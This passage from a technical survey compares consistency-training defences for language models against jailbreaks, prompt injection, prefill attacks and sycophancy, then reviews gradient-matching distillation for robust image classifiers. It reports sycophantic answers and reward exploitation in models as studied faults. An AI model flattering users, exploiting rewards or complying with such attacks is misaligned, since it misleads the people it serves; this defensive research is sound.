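The two losses also change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, matching outputs moved the activations for clean and manipulated prompts further apart, while matching activations barely lowered the output loss. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, using both losses gave almost the same result as matching outputs alone, perhaps because the activation term had a very small weight.

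The sycophancy experiments also support using a copy of the model itself as the teacher. Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when it was trained on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only to 89.1% when it was trained on its own answers.

### Adaptive attacks favour activations

Fixed collections of jailbreaks, like a single untuned attack on an image classifier, are not adapted to the model being defended. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Their five models reason at length before answering. They trained with both targets on the same 100 or so pairs of prompts, plus ordinary requests to preserve normal behaviour.

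The adaptive columns below give the share of harmful requests for which at least one of 40 attempts succeeded. The last two columns give the loss in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Fixed, activations | Fixed, outputs | Adaptive, activations | Adaptive, outputs | MMLU loss, activations | MMLU loss, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1% | 1% | 7.9 | 2.4 |
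| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 18.4% | 0% | 30% | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4% | 51.0% | 14% | 36% | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2% | 14.3% | 33% | 57% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 15.3% | 5.8 | 2.4 |

Activation matching was at least as robust as output matching against every adaptive attacker, but it lost more general knowledge. Irpan and colleagues found the opposite order on jailbreaks. The long reasoning is a likely cause of the difference, because the activation loss covers only about six tokens just before the reasoning starts, whereas the output loss is spread over everything the model then writes. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing a defended model's reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance. Models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on outputs complied. But the two papers also used different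 models, training data and attacks, so the reasoning may not explain the whole reversal.

On Qwen3-8B, activation matching and output matching both kept the success rate of prompt injections to 4% or less on three fixed benchmarks. An adaptive attacker with eight attempts at each example succeeded far more often, on 59.3% of examples with activation matching and 94.4% with output matching. Activation matching also did better on three of the other four models, but neither defence worked on Gemma-4-E4B.

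### Outputs on the student's own text

The weakness of BCT may lie in its fixed answers and not in outputs as a target. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the student $S$ write its own answer $y$ to the manipulated prompt. The frozen original $T$ then scores each token of that answer as a reply to the clean prompt, and training lowers

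$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim S(\cdot|p')} \sum_t \left[\log S(y_t \mid y_{<t}, p') - \log T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, p)\right]$$

A token raises the loss if the student assigns it high probability after $p'$ but the teacher assigns it low probability after $p$. Training therefore corrects the student on the text it produces, including its mistakes.

Across three models, the new method reduced sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. After BCT, an adaptive attacker succeeded on about 12% of held-out harmful requests on Qwen3-4B and 4% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% after the new method. Training GPT-OSS-20B against jailbreaks with BCT also reduced its accuracy to single digits on all three capability tests, while the new method preserved much more of it. Han and colleagues did not test activation matching, so it is unclear whether that or the new method is stronger. *SecOPD*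 (2026) applies the same design to prompt injection.

For agents that use outside tools, *RAISED* (2026) instead keeps the teacher's text and trains the student on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. The student matches these probabilities both with and without an injection in the tool's output. This is the same loss as RSLAD's, with one term for clean inputs and one for perturbed inputs, but without the inner maximisation.

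### Failures without a clean counterpart

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared outputs with three internal targets: the residual stream, the hidden values of the feed-forward layers, and the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The study measured how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. Averaged over five models, matching outputs left 78% of this bias, while matching the residual stream left 4% and matching the attention weights left 2%. Output matching worked far better in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, so its effect on sycophancy seems to depend heavily on how it is set up. On a different sycophancy benchmark, no target lowered the rate much, with reductions from 90% to between 78% and 84%.

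Attention was also the only one of the new internal targets to lower the average jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm, from 35% to 27%. But on a small Qwen model that had almost always refused, the rate rose from 6% to 27%.

Outputs worked much better as targets when the problem lay in the response or the course of a conversation. Matching outputs eliminated the extra compliance caused by prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. It also nearly eliminated the distressed replies that one Gemma model gave after repeated rejection by the user, whereas all three internal targets made those replies worse. Output matching requires only an example of a good reply. Gautam and colleagues point out that internal targets have no matching activations to copy for the earlier turns of such a conversation, because those turns don't exist in the clean prompt.

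### When the original copy is a poor teacher

A copy of the model used as its teacher can pass on only behaviour the model already has, including any faults that appear on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak pairs for which the model refused the clean request, because otherwise they would have trained it to comply more consistently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested related methods on models with deliberately induced faults. Training reduced some faults, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but strengthened sycophancy.

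Training a model to fix one problem can also make another worse. When Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model to stay calm under rejection, its jailbreak rate rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because it had learned to keep engaging when it should have refused.

### How far this bears on image classifiers

The CLIP experiments are the closer comparison because they also limit the change to each pixel value and use attacks from AutoAttack, although their budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 are smaller than the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10. They don't compare activations with a teacher's soft labels, because TeCoA uses true labels. They show that matching activations on perturbed images mainly protects clean accuracy and has a smaller, less consistent effect on robustness. This fits the small gains that classifiers made when they matched activations on perturbed images. Activations had a large advantage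 over soft labels when classifiers trained only on clean images, but that experiment is impossible when the teacher is a frozen copy.

The language-model results carry over less well. A perturbation budget defines a set of inputs that an attack can search along the gradient, but nobody can list all the ways to rewrite a request. Deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded also takes judgement. When Irpan and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand, they agreed with their automated judge on 91% of decisions about harmful answers and 79% of those about unnecessary refusals.

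Training differs too. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the defence of language models as a min-max problem like that of Mądry and colleagues, in which the attack searches for the prompt. But most of the methods above prepare their manipulated prompts in advance, and *LocalAlign* (2026) notes that existing defences against prompt injection follow adversarial training only in part. Preparing prompts in advance resembles training a classifier on a fixed set of adversarial examples, which added little robustness to Goldblum and colleagues' student when the examples targeted the teacher. The gap between language models' robustness to fixed attacks and to adaptive ones may therefore reflect the choice of training inputs as much as the choice of target.

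## Matching input gradients directly

A student that matches its teacher's input gradients learns to respond to small changes in the image as the teacher does. In early experiments, some students that matched gradients on clean images seemed almost as robust as adversarially trained networks, but most of those results came from short PGD attacks. The students were often much less robust to longer or stronger attacks.

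### What a robust network's gradient looks like

The input gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like noise when plotted as an image, while that of an adversarially trained one resembles the object in the photograph. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) credits Tsipras and colleagues with first observing these "perceptually aligned gradients". In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them under randomized smoothing, so they are not just a side effect of adversarial training. Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of an image.

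Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the loss gradients of an ordinarily trained Swin Transformer and an adversarially trained one. The absolute values of the gradient added up to an average of 3,892 per ImageNet image for the ordinary network and 37 for the robust one. The robust network's gradients also tended to be larger at pixels where the image had stronger edges. The correlation between gradient size and edge strength (both on a logarithmic scale) was +0.57 for that network, compared with −0.44 for the ordinary one.

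When the gradient is small, a small perturbation raises the loss only slightly. When the gradient is concentrated on the outlines of an object, an attacker has to alter the object itself, because changes to a flat background have little effect.

### A bound on robustness from the gradient's alignment

Etmann and colleagues gave this observation a mathematical form, which Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, use to motivate gradient matching. Let $z_i$ be the highest logit for an image $x$ and $z_j$ any other. The linearised robustness of the network at $x$ is

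$$\rho(x) = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_i(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x)\|}$$

If the network were linear, $\rho$ would be the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Now let $g$ be the gradient of the difference between the two highest logits. The theorem states that

$$\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \frac{C}{\|g\|}, \qquad \alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|}$$

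where $C$ is a positive constant. The alignment $\alpha$ is large when the gradient points along the image, so that the two look alike.

In the two-coordinate problem, both networks are linear and pass through zero, so $\rho$ equals $\alpha$. At $(1, 0.1)$ the robust teacher's margin gradient is $(2, 0)$, which gives an alignment of 1. The non-robust student's is $(0, 20)$, which gives 0.1. These alignments are also the distances from the point to the two decision boundaries.

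The theorem is much weaker for real networks. It gives an upper limit on robustness, so high alignment allows robustness but does not guarantee it. For example, a network with the margin $2x_1 - 1.98$ has the same gradient and alignment as the teacher, but its boundary is only 0.01 away from the clean point. Linearised robustness also does not describe a network that is nonlinear within the perturbation budget. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight and that the loss gradients they match only approximate $g$. They rely on experiments to show that robustness transfers.

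### The second backward pass

Matching gradients takes more computation per image than matching labels or activations. Write $J_S$ and $J_T$ for the loss gradients of student and teacher with respect to the image. Computing $J_S$ takes one forward and one backward pass, but the student's weights $\theta$ then have to change so that $J_S$ moves towards $J_T$. For a squared distance, the weight update needs

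$$\nabla_\theta \|J_S - J_T\|^2 = 2\left(\frac{\partial J_S}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}(J_S - J_T)$$

$J_S$ is a derivative, so $\partial J_S/\partial\theta$ is a second derivative, taken once with respect to the image and once with respect to the weights. Software computes the product without storing the full matrix, by backpropagating through the first backward pass. Drucker and LeCun introduced this technique in 1991 as double backpropagation.

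Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch when training penalises the loss gradient, two for ordinary training, and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. The measured times were nearly proportional, at 1.85, 0.75 and 2.94 seconds per batch respectively. A teacher adds one forward and one backward pass, but needs no second backward pass because its weights stay fixed.

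In the same experiments, performance also collapsed without an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, because the gradients changed so much in size early in training. The two distillation methods described below both used plain stochastic gradient descent, which may have limited how well their students matched the teacher.

### IGAM

The method of Chan and colleagues, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM), transfers robustness between datasets. The teacher has trained adversarially on one dataset and the student learns to classify another, so the teacher first needs a new set of classes. Training goes as follows:

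1. Replace the teacher's last layer with a new one for the student's classes. Train only that layer, on clean images from the student's dataset, for about five to ten epochs. Then freeze the whole teacher.
2. Pass a clean image through both networks and compute their loss gradients, $J_T$ and $J_S$, for the true label.
3. Show the gradients to a discriminator, a small network that estimates the probability that a gradient came from the teacher. Train the student to mislead it.
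4. Penalise the squared distance between $J_S$ and $J_T$.
5. Every five or ten steps, update the discriminator so that it separates the two kinds of gradient better.

With $h$ for the discriminator's estimate, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IGAM}} = \mathrm{CE}\left(S(x), y\right) + \lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\left[\log h(J_T) + \log\left(1-h(J_S)\right)\right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{diff}}\,\|J_S - J_T\|_2^2$$

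"Adversarial" in the method's name refers to the contest between student and discriminator, as in a generative adversarial network. The method does not train the student on adversarial examples.

Chan and colleagues prove that the discriminator term is at its minimum when $J_S=J_T$, but their proof requires only that the student's and teacher's gradients have the same distribution. A student could in principle minimize the term by producing teacher-like gradients for the wrong images. The squared distance rules this out by comparing the two gradients for each image.

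The datasets can also have images of different sizes. IGAM applies a linear operation to convert each image before it reaches the teacher, then uses the chain rule to compute the teacher's gradient with respect to the original pixels. A teacher trained on MNIST takes 28 × 28 greyscale images, so for CIFAR-10 the conversion averages the three colour values and crops two pixels from every side. The teacher's gradient is then zero along the border. To stop the discriminator from identifying the teacher's gradient by this border, Chan and colleagues crop both gradients before passing them to the discriminator. For a teacher trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 images in 200 classes, they tried three conversions of the CIFAR-10 images: enlarging them, padding them with zeros, and enlarging them with a trained layer called a transposed convolution.

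### Accuracy as the attack lengthens

The students were WideResNets trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives their accuracy against PGD at 8/255 for different numbers of steps. "Fine-tuned" networks are robust networks from the other dataset whose last layer was trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They closely resemble the teachers, whose last layers were trained for less time.

| Network | Clean | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
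|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuned, MNIST | 33.4% | 0.44% | 0.15% | 0.12% | – |
| IGAM, MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 63.6% | 56.9% | 43.5% | – |
| Fine-tuned, Tiny-ImageNet | 77.2% | 33.9% | 28.0% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
| IGAM, transposed convolution | 93.2% | 58.8% | 44.5% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| IGAM, random padding | 88.3% | 43.9% | 40.1% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
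| IGAM, central padding | 87.9% | 52.2% | 46.6% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| IGAM, enlarged images | 88.7% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 43.0% |

At 20 attack steps, the student of the MNIST teacher is only 2.4 points less robust than the adversarially trained network and over six points more accurate on clean images. However, the student's robust accuracy was still falling quickly. It fell 6.7 points between 5 and 10 steps and 13.4 between 10 and 20, an average of 1.34 points per step in both intervals, while the adversarially trained network's fell 8.2 points and then 1.4. Chan and colleagues give no result beyond 20 steps for this student, and its true robust accuracy is probably well below the 43.5% measured there.

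The transposed-convolution student has higher robust accuracy than adversarial training against a 5-step attack, but at 100 steps it has less than half as much and falls below even the fine-tuned network. The students with enlarged or centrally padded images lose at most about two points between 20 and 100 steps. Their clean accuracy is close to that of adversarial training, so the large gain in clean accuracy appears only in the students whose robustness kept falling as the attack got longer.

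A plateau doesn't prove robustness either. The student with random padding seems to settle at 37.6% under PGD, but a single step of the fast gradient sign method reduces its accuracy to 35.8%. Those perturbations lie within the same budget, so PGD could have found them, and even 100 steps of PGD overestimate this student's robustness.

### AutoAttack on a related method

IGAM seems to have no published AutoAttack result. The nearest evidence is for JARN, an earlier method that shares three authors with IGAM and comes from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019). JARN has no teacher. A small extra layer adjusts the range of values in the classifier's loss gradient, and a discriminator then compares the result with the training image. The classifier therefore learns to produce gradients that look like photographs. Training also adds uniform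 random noise to the images.

On CIFAR-10, JARN reached 93.9% clean accuracy. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy was 67.2% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against 5 steps of PGD, 27.6% against 10 and 15.5% against 20. Much of its resistance to short attacks came from the noise, since training with the noise alone gave 44.6% against 5 steps and 7.48% against 20.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the JARN network and reduced its accuracy to 0.26%. The result for each component helps to explain the failure:

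| Attack | Accuracy of JARN |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 2.06% |
| APGD-DLR | 0.53% |
| FAB | 58.13% |
| Square Attack | 71.43% |
| All four combined | 0.26% |

Unlike with defensive distillation, the cross-entropy attack succeeded on almost every image once it had 100 steps and an automatic step size. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, mostly failed. So the gradients were useful to an attacker, but only over a longer search. Chan and colleagues had concluded that JARN's robustness did not depend on gradient masking, because adversarial examples made for another network worked less well against it than direct attacks. Their test can detect useless gradients, but not a loss surface on which PGD needs more steps.

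*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a very large gap between accuracy under a single-step attack and under AutoAttack as a sign of gradient masking. JARN's gap is 67 points. IGAM's student of the MNIST teacher has nearly the same clean accuracy and single-step accuracy (67.8%) as JARN, though it resists 20 steps of PGD much better. It would probably lose a great deal of accuracy under AutoAttack too. The students with enlarged or padded images might lose less, but nobody appears to have tested them.

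### KDIGA

KDIGA, introduced earlier for its two propositions, drops the discriminator and adds soft labels. Shao and colleagues train the student on clean images with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KDIGA}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{CE}}\,\mathrm{CE}\left(S(x), y\right) + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\tau^2 D\left(S^\tau(x), T^\tau(x)\right) + \lambda_{\mathrm{IGA}}\,\|J_S - J_T\|_2$$

They also combined it with ARD in two ways. In one version, the student matches soft labels on perturbed images but gradients on clean ones. In the other, it matches both on perturbed images, and the teacher's soft labels and gradients also come from those images.

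The table shows MobileNetV2 students of a WideResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The attack is 20-step PGD with three different budgets.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.92% | 82.36% | 72.28% | 56.68% |
| Ordinary, no teacher | 91.82% | 7.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Soft labels, clean images | 92.56% | 42.74% | 12.55% | 5.97% |
| KDIGA | 93.03% | 60.68% | 30.16% | 17.81% |
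| ARD | 91.65% | 80.35% | 49.49% | 20.73% |
| ARD with gradients on clean images | 92.22% | 83.29% | 53.46% | 25.85% |
| ARD with gradients on perturbed images | 90.67% | 81.82% | 52.58% | 27.50% |

Adding gradient matching to clean-image distillation tripled robust accuracy at 8/255 and slightly raised clean accuracy. KDIGA was roughly as robust as ARD at 8/255, but ARD led by almost 20 points at the smaller budgets, although Shao and colleagues describe the two methods' robustness as comparable. Gradient matching also raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 5.1 to 6.8 points for students trained on perturbed images.

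All these students are far less robust than they could be, because half the weight in their output losses went to the true labels. Shao and colleagues say that ARD becomes more robust without the true-label term, but they kept it to preserve clean accuracy. Without true labels, Goldblum and colleagues' MobileNetV2 student of a TRADES WideResNet reached 50.42% with ARD, compared with 20.73% here. Even with soft labels on clean images, their student reached 21.69%, more than KDIGA achieved by adding gradients. The experiments differ in other ways too, but they suggest that removing the true labels may improve robustness more than adding a gradient term. The KDIGA results don't show whether gradients would still help a student trained without true labels.

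*How and When Adversarial Robustness Improves in Knowledge Distillation?*, a follow-up by Shao, Yi and colleagues, reports 25.35% for KDIGA with the same teacher and student architectures. The gradient term had a tenth of its earlier weight, and training lasted 150 epochs instead of 200. The weaker gradient term coincided with higher measured robustness, so the size of KDIGA's benefit is uncertain.

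The follow-up also says that KDIGA's robustness holds only against first-order attacks such as PGD and that the students remain vulnerable to AutoAttack, though it gives no AutoAttack figure for plain KDIGA on CIFAR-10. To reduce this vulnerability, Shao and colleagues perturb each image by one step, using the input gradient they have already computed, and do all the matching on the perturbed images. After 15 epochs, a PreActResNet-18 student reached 41.00% against AutoAttack at 8/255, with 75.54% clean accuracy. The change improves robustness with little extra computation, but it relies on a form of adversarial training.

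### Transfer from the teacher or smoothing of the student

A gradient-matching student might become more robust because it copies what its teacher knows, or simply because its own gradients become smaller. Expanding the squared distance shows how the two effects combine:

$$\|J_S - J_T\|^2 = \|J_S\|^2 - 2\,\langle J_S, J_T\rangle + \|J_T\|^2$$

The first term penalises the size of the student's gradient and would be the same without a teacher. The third term doesn't depend on the student, so only the second carries information from the teacher to the student.

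A robust teacher usually has much smaller gradients than an ordinary network, so the first term dominates at the start of training. In the two-coordinate problem, the loss gradients at $(1, 0.1)$ are $(-0.24, 0)$ for the teacher and $(0, -2.4)$ for the student. The squared distance between them is 5.82, of which 5.76 is the squared size of the student's gradient. The teacher's pattern becomes important only after the student's gradient has shrunk to a similar size.

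Smoothing alone can produce a lot of robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied a gradient penalty without a teacher and came within five points of adversarial training on ImageNet. IGAM's MNIST experiment also looks more like smoothing than transfer. The fine-tuned MNIST network classifies a third of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and almost none under attack, so a teacher like it has hardly any robustness on these images to pass on.

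The follow-up to KDIGA removed the robust teacher. It used the KDIGA loss to distill an ordinarily trained MobileNetV2 into a network of the same architecture, then used each student as the next teacher. Random dropout in the last layer kept training from getting stuck. After one round, accuracy against 20-step PGD rose from zero to 32.98%, or 24.32% without dropout. After six rounds it was 50.77%, with 94.43% clean accuracy. The first student was about as robust against PGD as the student of the TRADES teacher, although its own teacher was not robust.

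These students are also vulnerable to AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. An ordinary network is so confident on its training images that its loss gradients there are often close to zero. A student can match these gradients by becoming smoother or by becoming equally confident, and becoming equally confident produces gradient masking. Clean accuracy also increased, whereas real robustness normally reduces it, which is another reason to doubt the 50.77%.

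AutoAttack results on ImageNet give better evidence that both smoothing and transfer contribute. Shao and colleagues distilled two teachers, an ordinarily trained vision transformer and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, into a ResNet-18. Perturbation budgets are fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.003 is slightly below 1/255.

| Teacher of the ResNet-18 | Clean | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
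|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 68.7% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 60.0% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 45.9% | 31.9% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

At a budget of 0.003, the transformer had only 6.0% robust accuracy, and its student was four times as robust. The student can't have inherited that gain, which probably comes from smoothing. Smoothing would also fit the student's loss of nearly nine points in clean accuracy. Using the robust teacher instead raised the student's robust accuracy by another seven points at 0.003 and nine at 0.005. These differences may reflect transfer, although the two teachers also differ in architecture. At 0.01, about 2.5/255, even the robust teacher's student had only 3.9% robust accuracy, compared with 30.0% for the teacher. A more direct test would train the same student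 with $J_T$ set to zero, which leaves only the smoothing, but Shao and colleagues do not report one.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, isolated the direction of the gradient from its size. They had no robust teacher and used only clean images. For each class $k$, they trained the gradient of the logit $z_k$ to point in a chosen direction $g_k$:

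$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\left(f(x), y\right) + \lambda \sum_k \left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x z_k(x),\, g_k(x)\right)\right]$$

The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so this loss does not directly penalise large gradients. The simplest targets pointed from the image towards another image of class $k$, or towards the average of all images in that class. A better target came from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. The model can estimate the direction that makes a noisy image more plausible in general and the direction that makes it more plausible as a picture of class $k$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the direction that makes class $k$ more likely.

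| Target for the gradients | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 93.61% | 0.00% |
| Nearest image of the class | 80.65% | 7.51% |
| Average image of the class | 81.41% | 11.24% |
| One fixed image of the class | 79.46% | 13.50% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 23.97% |
| None, adversarial training | 82.49% | 37.59% |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18s trained with the diffusion model's directions reached almost 24% robust accuracy under an attack that left JARN with 0.26%, while cruder directions gave much less. The content of a gradient target therefore matters, so real transfer from a robust teacher remains possible. Ganz and colleagues also controlled the gradients of all ten logits, whereas JARN, IGAM and KDIGA use the single gradient of the loss, in which the contributions of different classes can cancel or vanish. This may partly explain why Ganz and colleagues'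 networks were more robust than JARN, though their clean accuracy fell by 15 points and they remained well behind adversarial training.

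## Matching input gradients through differences in output

Comparing a network's outputs at two nearby points gives an estimate of its slope without differentiation. The indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM) of Lee and colleagues uses such comparisons to match the student's gradients to the teacher's. Lee and Chung added IGDM to AdaAD as the gradient term in their comparison of 15 teachers. IGDM needs no second backward pass. It is always used with adversarial training, and its students remain robust under AutoAttack, unlike students trained so far by plain gradient matching on clean images.

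### How close robust networks are to linear

Two points reveal the slope of a function only if the function is nearly straight between them. To check this, Lee and colleagues added uniform random noise $\xi$ of up to 8/255 to every pixel value of CIFAR-100 images and calculated the share of the output that a linear approximation misses:

$$\frac{\left\|f(x+\xi) - f(x) - \left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\xi\right\|}{\|f(x+\xi)\|}$$

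The share was 0.012 for two public robust teachers and 0.016 for a third. For a ResNet-18, the share kept growing during ordinary training but stayed small during adversarial training and ARD. The linear approximation is therefore reasonable for the student as well as the teacher, as long as the student trains on perturbed images.

This measurement can make a large error look small, because it divides the remainder by the whole output rather than by the change in the output. If an output vector has length 20 and the noise moves it by 0.4, a remainder of 1.2% is 0.24, more than half of the change. The measurement also uses random noise, which moves a network's output much less than the attack perturbations that IGDM uses. The worst-case measurements of Qin and colleagues, described earlier, give stronger support.

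### From a difference to a gradient

Let $\delta$ be the perturbation that the inner maximisation has found for an image $x$. IGDM evaluates each network at $x+\delta$ and at the mirror point $x-\delta$. Subtracting one linear approximation from the other gives

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx 2\left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\delta$$

The output at $x$ cancels. So does the quadratic part of the remainder, which is the same at both points, and this makes the estimate more accurate than one from $x$ and $x+\delta$. The loss compares the two networks' differences:

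$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IGDM}} = D\left(f_S(x+\delta) - f_S(x-\delta),\; f_T(x+\delta) - f_T(x-\delta)\right)$$

Lee and colleagues use a KL divergence for $D$ and report almost the same results with absolute or squared distances. They add the term to the loss of an existing method, with a coefficient that rises from zero to $\alpha$ during training. Updating the network's weights needs only ordinary backpropagation, because the loss contains outputs and no derivatives.

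In the two-coordinate problem, the teacher's margin is $2x_1$ and the student's is $20x_2$. For the clean point $(1, 0.1)$ and $\delta = (-0.2, -0.2)$, the two evaluation points are $(0.8, -0.1)$ and $(1.2, 0.3)$. The teacher's margins there are 1.6 and 2.4, a difference of −0.8. The student's are −2 and 6, a difference of −8. The student's IGDM loss is therefore large, although there was no gap between the two models on the clean data.

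The output differences also have a separate component for each class. In the three-class counterexample to Shao and colleagues' proposition, where the student's logits were $(2, 10u, -10u)$, a perturbation of $\delta=0.25$ gives the student a difference of $(0, 5, -5)$ and the teacher a difference of zero. IGDM therefore detects a mismatch that does not appear in the loss gradient.

However, each comparison covers only one direction. A student with the margin $2x_2$ has the same difference as the teacher, −0.8, for $\delta = (-0.2, -0.2)$, although it relies entirely on the coordinate that an attacker can reverse. A perturbation of $(-0.2, 0.2)$ would reveal this, because the student's difference would be +0.8 and the teacher's −0.8. An image with 3,072 pixel values has 3,072 independent directions, and training for 200 epochs tests at most 200 of them. Lee and colleagues rely on the perturbations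 changing as the student changes. The untested directions probably matter less than their number suggests, because the attack keeps selecting directions in which the student's output changes a lot.

### Gains over label matching

The next table gives results for ResNet-18 students trained on CIFAR-100 with the BDM-AT teacher, which has 38.83% AutoAttack accuracy. In the first two rows, the teacher affects the student only through IGDM.

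| Base method | Clean, alone | Clean, with IGDM | AutoAttack, alone | AutoAttack, with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 55.80% | 60.83% | 18.86% | 29.16% |
| TRADES | 53.56% | 60.88% | 22.02% | 25.50% |
| ARD | 61.51% | 61.62% | 24.77% | 28.79% |
| IAD | 59.92% | 62.99% | 25.15% | 27.76% |
| RSLAD | 60.22% | 62.06% | 26.76% | 29.78% |
| AdaAD | 64.43% | 64.44% | 28.06% | 30.32% |

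Adding IGDM never lowers clean accuracy, and plain adversarial training with IGDM beats every label-matching method without it. MobileNetV2 students also improved, from 24.33% to 27.50% with ARD and from 23.80% to 27.43% with AdaAD. IGDM also made up for a weaker search for perturbations. AdaAD does worse with the simpler PGD search, but when Lee and colleagues added IGDM to that version, the student still reached 29.34%.

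They chose $\alpha$ by grid search for each combination of method, teacher, student and data set, and the chosen values ranged from 0.2 to 220. The other methods kept their published settings, so IGDM had a tuning advantage. That advantage can't account for much of the gain with ARD, though, because every weight they tried from 20 to 300 gave between 27.85% and 28.79%.

The gains are smaller on other data sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a teacher at 21.78%, adding IGDM to ARD raised a PreActResNet-18 student from 19.48% to 20.57%, and adding it to AdaAD raised the student from 20.60% to 21.17%. On SVHN, a data set of house numbers, IGDM added 4.7 points to ARD but only one to AdaAD. On CIFAR-10, with the Chen teacher and a ResNet-18 student, it added 0.7 points to ARD and 1.2 to AdaAD.

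### Later tests by other groups

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, which shares its first author with the IGDM paper, reports smaller gains on CIFAR-10. Across its 15 teachers, adding IGDM to AdaAD raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0 to 1.25 points. With the Chen WideResNet-34-10, the gain was 0.2 points, compared with 1.2 in the original experiment with the same teacher and student architecture. One possible reason is the weight, which was 1 in the later experiments and 5 in the original. On CIFAR-100, with a WideResNet-70-16 teacher and three random seeds, robust accuracy rose from 23.15% to 24.81%, a gain much larger than the standard deviations of about 0.3. Clean accuracy fell from 58.57% to 56.36%.

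The same paper reuses two ideas from IGDM in SAAD, its entropy-weighted method. SAAD compares outputs at $x+\delta$ and $x$ instead of at two mirror points. It also uses the teacher's linearity to make AdaAD's inner maximisation nearly four times faster. It computes one gradient of the teacher's logit for the correct class at the clean image and extrapolates from there, instead of running the teacher at every PGD step.

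Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), the group that also developed CGARD, tested IGDM independently in *CARD*. They added it to AdaAD, using WideResNet teachers with AutoAttack accuracy of 53.77% or 54.33% on CIFAR-10 and 29.19% on CIFAR-100.

| Data set and teacher | Student | AdaAD, clean | With IGDM, clean | AdaAD, AutoAttack | With IGDM, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.05% | 82.81% | 51.90% | 52.75% |
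| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | MobileNetV2 | 83.34% | 81.39% | 49.57% | 50.20% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.28% | 83.78% | 52.02% | 52.65% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | MobileNetV2 | 83.86% | 81.48% | 49.95% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-18 | 58.91% | 58.49% | 27.80% | 28.17% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | MobileNetV2 | 57.95% | 57.12% | 25.55% | 27.44% |

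IGDM improved robustness in every row, but by less than a point in five of the six, and clean accuracy always fell. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 student was already within 1.4 points of its teacher without IGDM, so it had little room to improve. In the original experiment with the BDM-AT teacher, the gap was more than ten points. But IGDM can also add little when the gap is large. On CIFAR-10, the Bartoldson teacher is almost 30 points more robust than its AdaAD student, and IGDM added only 0.07 points.

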